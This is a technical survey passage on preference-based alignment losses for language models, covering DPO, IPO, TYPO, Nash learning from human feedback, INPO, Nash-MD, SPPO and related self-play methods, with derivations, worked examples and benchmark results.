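Hu and colleagues propose three properties that a loss should have. Like Xiao and colleagues, they take the ideal policy to be the one that matches people's choice probabilities when preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

The first requirement, preservation, is that training should leave the policy unchanged on prompts where the reference policy is already ideal, while improving it on others. It has been proved that no loss in a broad family, which includes DPO, f-DPO and IPO, can do this. In the three-response example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the ideal policy is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). If the reference policy already equals this and is also the opponent, IPO at τ = 0.1 changes it to about (0.002, 0.038, 0.960), because the win rates favour response 3 even when the reference policy already does.

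The second requirement is interpolation, meaning that the optimum should approach the reference policy as the penalty strengthens and the ideal policy as it weakens. No loss in the family meets it either. A weaker version requires only that the optimum approach the single best response as the penalty vanishes. IPO meets this version even when every label is unanimous, but DPO meets it only if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. In a simulation with an ideal policy of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a tiny penalty, both methods put nearly all the probability on the best response.

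The third requirement is that the justification for a loss still holds when training is limited. The closed forms behind DPO and IPO assume an unrestricted policy, but in practice early stopping, weight decay and limited network capacity restrict it. Hu and colleagues added the same weight-decay term to DPO and to RLHF with the true reward, and the two resulting policies differed more as the term grew.

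Their own loss, TYPO, meets all three requirements. It fits the winner's share of the pair's probability to the labels and adds a forward-KL penalty towards the reference policy. In the simulation, it came close to the ideal policy.

How much these results count against IPO depends on whether a policy should reproduce people's choice probabilities, which is a doubtful goal for factual questions that some annotators get wrong. TYPO also restores the Bradley–Terry assumption that IPO was meant to remove, because fitting π(y_w)/(π(y_w) + π(y_l)) to the labels treats log π as the Bradley–Terry reward. No policy can match all three 90% preferences in the cycle, and if all pairs are equally common, the uniform policy fits best.

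## Preferences as a game between policies

In the cycle where people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each 90% of the time, training against a fixed opponent with a weak penalty produced a policy that mostly returned c and so lost badly to b. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) aim instead for a policy that no opponent can beat on average.

### The game

Two players each choose a policy. Both policies answer the same prompt, and a randomly chosen person says which answer is better. Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that π's answer wins. Since P(π ≻ π′) + P(π′ ≻ π) = 1, whatever one player gains, the other loses. A Nash policy π* satisfies

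P(π* ≻ π) ≥ ½ for every policy π.

For a finite set of responses, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy et al., 2024) calls it the minimax winner. In the cycle, it is the uniform policy, against which each response wins exactly half the time. Any other policy loses to some opponent; for example, one that returns a too often loses to an opponent that returns c.

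There can be more than one Nash policy. If people are indifferent between all the responses, every policy is one. Munos and colleagues therefore charge each player for moving away from the reference policy:

J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π‖π_ref) + τ KL(π′‖π_ref).

The first player maximises J and the second minimises it. J is concave in π and convex in π′, so a more general minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy.

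### The equilibrium equation

At equilibrium, π* is the best penalised reply to itself. The best reply to any fixed opponent reweights the reference policy by the exponential of each response's win rate, so

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( P(y ≻ π*)/τ ) / Z(x).

This looks like the closed forms for DPO and IPO, but π* appears on both sides, so the equation must be solved to find the policy.

The equation has only one solution. Suppose π₁ and π₂ both satisfy it. Taking logarithms, subtracting one equation from the other, multiplying by π₁ − π₂ and summing over responses gives

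KL(π₁‖π₂) + KL(π₂‖π₁) = [ P(π₁ ≻ π₁) + P(π₂ ≻ π₂) − P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − P(π₂ ≻ π₁) ]/τ.

The first two terms in the bracket are each one half, and the last two probabilities add up to one, so the right-hand side is zero. Both divergences must therefore be zero, so the policies are identical. The uniqueness proof by Munos and colleagues uses the same cancellation. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution with the quantal response equilibrium, an older concept from game theory.

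One way to solve the equation is to put a guess on the right-hand side, compute the left-hand side, and repeat with the result as the new guess. The table shows this for the cycle, with π_ref = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and τ = 1.

| Round | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.645 | 0.244 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.637 | 0.244 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.246 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.246 | 0.118 |

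The first round gives the IPO optimum against the reference policy, and the later rounds account for the opponent's having changed too.

The penalty is so strong here that the equilibrium policy is still easy to beat. An opponent that always returns c wins 65.6% of the time, but its KL penalty of log 10 outweighs the gain in win rate. Weakening the penalty moves the equilibrium closer to the uniform policy.

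| τ | Equilibrium | Highest win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.636, 0.246, 0.118) | 65.6% |
| 0.1 | (0.461, 0.213, 0.327) | 59.9% |
| 0.01 | (0.343, 0.319, 0.338) | 51.0% |

As with IPO, the average win rate of ½ fixes the normalising constant, so the policy determines every response's win rate against it:

P(y ≻ π*) = ½ + τ[ log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − KL(π*‖π_ref) ].

For response a at τ = 1, this gives 0.551.

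### Taking smaller steps

Repeated substitution works only when the penalty is strong enough. At τ = 0.1, the policy returns *a* 78% of the time after the first round, *c* 86% of the time after the second, *b* 97% after the third and *a* 99% after the fourth. Each policy is the best reply to the one before it, and the policies cycle indefinitely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) warn of this instability in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about training image generators by self-play.

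The remedy is to penalise distance from the current policy π_t as well. Each round then has a closed form,

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ q_t(y) exp( η P(y ≻ o_t) ),

where q_t is the prior for that round, o_t is the opponent and η is a step size. Two of the main methods use as their prior a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference,

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ).

| Method | Prior | Opponent | What converges in theory |
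|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy reply | π_ref | π_t | Nothing, if τ is too small |
| Nash-MD | m_t | m_t | The last policy, to the penalised equilibrium |
| INPO | m_t | π_t | The average and the last policy, to the penalised equilibrium |
| SPPO | π_t | π_t | The average policy, to an equilibrium without a penalty |

Zhang and colleagues proposed iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO). If η = 1/τ (η = 10 at τ = 0.1), INPO reduces to the greedy reply. With η = 1, it spirals in to the equilibrium (0.461, 0.213, 0.327).

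To carry out a round, INPO draws pairs of responses from π_t, obtains a label for each pair and minimises

E[ ( log( π(y_w)/m_t(y_w) ) − log( π(y_l)/m_t(y_l) ) − η/2 )² ].

This is the IPO loss with m_t as the reference and 1/η as the penalty strength. The constants that normalise π_{t+1} and m_t cancel in the difference. The opponent generated the responses, so they are also independent draws from it, as the IPO loss requires.

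Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality gap of INPO's average policy, which is zero only at the equilibrium, shrinks at a rate of 1/√T after T rounds. If the step size shrinks over time, the KL divergence of the last policy from the equilibrium falls in proportion to 1/T. Convergence of the last policy matters in practice because deploying an average means storing every past model and picking one at random for each answer. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) improves the rate for the duality gap to 1/T.

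Nash-MD, the method of Munos and colleagues, plays against the mixture m_t instead of π_t. With η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), its last policy satisfies

KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

The step size has to shrink because the opponent differs slightly from the policy. With η fixed at 1 and τ = 0.1, Nash-MD would settle at about (0.454, 0.192, 0.355) in the cycle, close to but not at the equilibrium. The bound is loose. At τ = 0.1, it guarantees a divergence of 0.01 only after about 80,000 rounds, whereas experiments with language models often stop after three. Sampling whole responses exactly from m_t is also impractical, so implementations mix the two models' probabilities one token at a time.

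Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, drops the reference policy after the first round. It samples several responses from π_t, estimates each one's win rate against the others, and fits the update directly:

E[ ( log( π(y)/π_t(y) ) − η( P(y ≻ π_t) − ½ ) )² ].

The loss has no second response to cancel log Z, so Wu and colleagues replace log Z with η/2. For small η this is nearly right, because the average win rate of π_t against itself is ½. In the first round of the example, the true value is 0.508 rather than 0.5 when η = 1, and 5.54 rather than 5 when η = 10. With this approximation, SPPO gives each response its own target, whereas a pairwise loss fixes only the gap between winner and loser.

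Without a penalty, SPPO's last policy need not converge. In the cycle, the uniform policy u wins exactly half the time against any opponent, so one exact update changes the distance to it by

KL(u‖π_{t+1}) − KL(u‖π_t) = log E_{π_t}[ exp( η( P(y ≻ π_t) − ½ ) ) ].

This is positive by Jensen's inequality unless all the win rates are equal. The policy spirals outwards while the average of its positions approaches the centre. Chen, Zhou and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that an "optimistic" version of the update makes the last policy converge, provided that some Nash policy gives every response a positive probability. The cycle meets this condition, but language models do not, because they can produce nonsense that loses to everything else, and every unpenalised Nash policy gives that nonsense zero probability.

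### Online IPO

IPO itself finds the Nash policy if the model generates its own training pairs as it learns. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, established this link, which follows from a short calculation. Let

e(y) = log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − P(y ≻ π)/τ.

With responses from the current policy, the IPO loss is E[(e(y) − e(y′))²] plus a constant. Its gradient, with the sampling distribution and the opponent held fixed, is

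4 E_π[ e(y) ∇ log π(y) ],

because the average of ∇ log π under π is zero. The gradient of the penalised win rate against a frozen copy of the policy is −τ E_π[e(y) ∇ log π(y)]. The two point in exactly opposite directions, so lowering the online IPO loss is the same as improving the policy's play against itself. If the policy can represent any distribution, the gradient vanishes only when e(y) is the same for every response, which is the equilibrium equation.

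Minimising the same loss on previously collected data gives the best reply to a fixed opponent, so the source of the responses determines which problem the loss solves. Calandriello and colleagues also propose IPO-MD, which generates its data from a mixture like Nash-MD's.

### Results with language models

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used the language model PaLM 2 Large to judge the results. The opponent in training was the model itself, the fixed supervised model that all runs started from, or a geometric mixture of the two. The table gives win rates in per cent.

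| Opponent in training | Against supervised | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 98.3 | 48.9 | – |
| Mixture, 12.5% supervised | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| Mixture, 37.5% supervised | 98.7 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| Mixture, 75% supervised | 96.5 | 28.4 | 31.0 |
| Supervised model only | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 |

The 12.5% mixture beat all thirteen other models tested. The model trained against the fixed supervised model was the weakest of the trained models, and it was worse than the rest even at beating the supervised model. This does not fit the theoretical reason for avoiding a fixed opponent, which predicts that the model would be unusually good at beating that opponent but vulnerable to others. A plausible explanation is that a model learns little from further comparisons when it already wins most of them. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods carefully,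 and they caution that the experiment does not show that game-based training is better than RLHF.

Later methods were evaluated on AlpacaEval 2, with scores adjusted for length. Wu and colleagues used a 0.4-billion-parameter preference model to supply the labels and reached 28.5% with Mistral-7B and 38.8% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues reached 42.6% with INPO, starting from a supervised Llama-3-8B model. These figures can't be used to rank the methods because the starting models and label sources differ.

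The practical version of direct Nash optimisation (DNO) differs considerably from the theoretical one. In *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset and colleagues, 2024), the theoretical version uses the same update as SPPO and fits differences in win rate with a cross-entropy loss. The practical version replaces win rates with scores from a stronger model, adds that model's own answers to the candidates, keeps only pairs with a large score gap, and trains on them with ordinary DPO. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented it in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. Three rounds raised the adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B Instruct.

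Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence guarantees do not apply to this procedure. Scores were 6 to 10 points lower when they removed the stronger model's answers, removed pairs from earlier rounds, or used only the pairs that the stronger model won. Some of the gain therefore comes from imitating a better model rather than from the game. Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o was both teacher and judge, which probably favours models trained on its output. With open-weight models from the same family as judges, the gain was 62% as large for the Llama run and 82% as large for the Mistral run.

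### Self-play with other penalties

The game does not depend on reverse KL. With another f-divergence that keeps every response, the equilibrium condition is

P(y ≻ π*) = τ f′( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + λ(x).

The uniqueness argument still works, because f′ is increasing. Under forward KL, λ(x) is always ½ + τ, because under π* the win rates average ½ and π_ref/π* averages 1. In the cycle, forward KL gives the equilibrium (0.633, 0.249, 0.118) at τ = 1, which is almost the same as reverse KL's, and (0.415, 0.237, 0.348) at τ = 0.1, which is slightly more even than reverse KL's.

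*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) adds such a penalty to SPPO's loss as a separate term, so the method needs no closed form for the update. The paper proves that the last policy converges to the penalised equilibrium if the penalty is at least as strongly curved as negative entropy. Reverse KL meets this condition exactly, because its curvature for a single response is 1/π, the same as that of negative entropy. The curvature of forward KL is π_ref/π², which is too small once a response rises above its reference probability. Adding some reverse KL to the penalty gives it enough curvature.

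Tang and colleagues state that forward KL is the only penalty in their experiments that violates the condition, but chi-squared appears to violate it too. Its curvature is 1/π_ref, which stays finite as π approaches zero, while 1/π grows without limit. The mixture of chi-squared and KL in χPO would satisfy the condition.

The table shows results for Mistral-7B after three rounds. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlap, so lower values mean more variety.

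| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted (%) | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | – |
| Iterative DPO | 22.3 | – |
| SPPO, no penalty | 28.5 | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0 | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 34.2 | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.4 | 0.714 |

Running SPPO for nine rounds did not close the gap. Its best score was 29.2%, and its performance started to fall after the third round. The penalty helped other models less, raising Llama-3-8B's score from 38.8% to 43.7% and Gemma-2B's from 50.5% to 51.8%. Tang and colleagues tuned the penalties but ran SPPO with its default settings, which may explain part of the difference.

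Strengthening the forward-KL penalty on its own shortened answers and lowered the win rate. Tang and colleagues attribute this to forward KL not meeting the convergence condition, but chi-squared doesn't meet it either and still improved results. Another possible cause is that they had to clip the importance weights used to estimate forward KL. Reverse KL produced the most varied answers, despite its reputation for mode-seeking. This is consistent with the argument that its optimum keeps several modes when the reference policy has them.

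Other recent work changes the labels or the data instead. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that SPPO's win-rate margins are poorly calibrated and adjusts them according to how similar the two responses are in meaning. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most convergence proofs assume the preference probabilities are known, but a learner has to estimate them from labels.

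### Evidence that the policy generates itself

Each round of self-play is a posterior update in the same sense as IPO, with win rates against the current opponent as the evidence. Unrolling INPO's rounds from π₁ = π_ref gives

π_{T+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( η Σ_{t≤T} (1 − ητ)^(T−t) P(y ≻ π_t) ).

The reference policy is still the prior, and recent opponents count for more than old ones. The weights add up to almost 1/τ after many rounds, so the total strength of the evidence stays fixed. SPPO has no such discounting. Because win rates are averages over the opponent's responses, its rounds combine into

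π_{T+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( ηT P(y ≻ π̄_T) ),

where π̄_T is the average of the policies so far. This is the best reply to that average under a penalty of strength 1/(ηT), which weakens with every round. The formula helps explain why SPPO eventually overoptimises and why adding a penalty helps.

The equilibrium has the form of a posterior, but its evidence factor, exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ), depends on the equilibrium itself. In ordinary inference the evidence does not depend on the prior, whereas here changing the prior π_ref changes the evidence even if nobody's preferences change. If π_ref is uniform, every response in the cycle has a win rate of ½ at equilibrium, so the factor is the same for all of them. With π_ref = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and τ = 1, the win rates are 0.551, 0.293 and 0.656.

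As a result, it fails the order test. Solving the game at τ = 1, then solving it again with that solution as the new reference, gives (0.656, 0.202, 0.142), while solving it once at τ = 0.5 gives (0.647, 0.207, 0.146). A developer who trains in stages and wants a particular equilibrium must therefore keep the original reference, as Nash-MD and INPO do.

### The case for Nash policies, and the objections

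Group preferences can form a cycle even when every individual is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three people rank three responses as c ≻ a ≻ b, b ≻ c ≻ a and a ≻ b ≻ c. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. No reward can represent this cycle. Any single response would lose to another by two votes to one, but the uniform policy, which picks each response with equal probability, does not lose to any other policy.

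They also argue that a Nash policy changes more smoothly as the population changes. In a second example, three groups of nearly equal size each have one strong preference, and these preferences form a cycle. If one group is 1.5 percentage points smaller than the others, maximising a Bradley–Terry reward puts all the probability on one response, while the Nash policy is about (0.338, 0.338, 0.323). The contrast is sharp only because the reward is maximised without a KL penalty. With one, such a small difference in reward would barely move the policy unless β were also very small.

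Maximising wins can lead to a different policy from maximising reward even when preferences contain no cycles. Suppose preferences follow Bradley–Terry, three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the model can represent only policies that return response 1 exactly twice as often as response 2. The policy (2/3, 1/3, 0) has the highest average reward, 0.73 compared with 0.69 for always returning response 3, but response 3 beats that policy in 50.5% of comparisons.

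One objection is that a Nash policy preserves diversity only when preferences cycle. If one response beats each of the others, even by 51% to 49%, the unpenalised Nash policy always returns it, whatever the minority prefers. The penalty reduces this effect. For example, with the same 51% to 49% split, τ = 0.01 and two responses that are equally probable under the reference policy, the penalised policy returns the preferred one 73% of the time. With only two responses, however, the gap between their win rates is the same against every opponent, so self-play has the same optimum as IPO.

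The guarantee is also an average over people and random draws. In the example with three people, the uniform policy gives each person their least favourite answer a third of the time. A policy that adapted its answer to the person asking would serve all three better.

With unlimited data, self-play would reach the same Nash policy with a Bradley–Terry reward model refitted in every round as with a model of general preferences. Self-play, like IPO, needs only win rates, and a reward fitted to the current policy's responses predicts these correctly even when preferences cycle. Rewards fail on cycles when developers keep using them after the policy has changed, without refitting them. A general preference model can remain valid from round to round, which saves labels, but only if it is accurate on the new responses.

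The experiments do not show that language models improve because these methods handle cycles. In the comparison by Munos and colleagues, self-play, RLHF and one of the averaged models form a cycle, but each wins only about 51% of its comparisons with the next. The methods that score well also train on fresh responses, which may explain much of their advantage over DPO on fixed data. A better test would use the same fresh responses and labels for two methods, only one of which aims for a Nash policy, and compare them on prompts where people's preferences are known to cycle.
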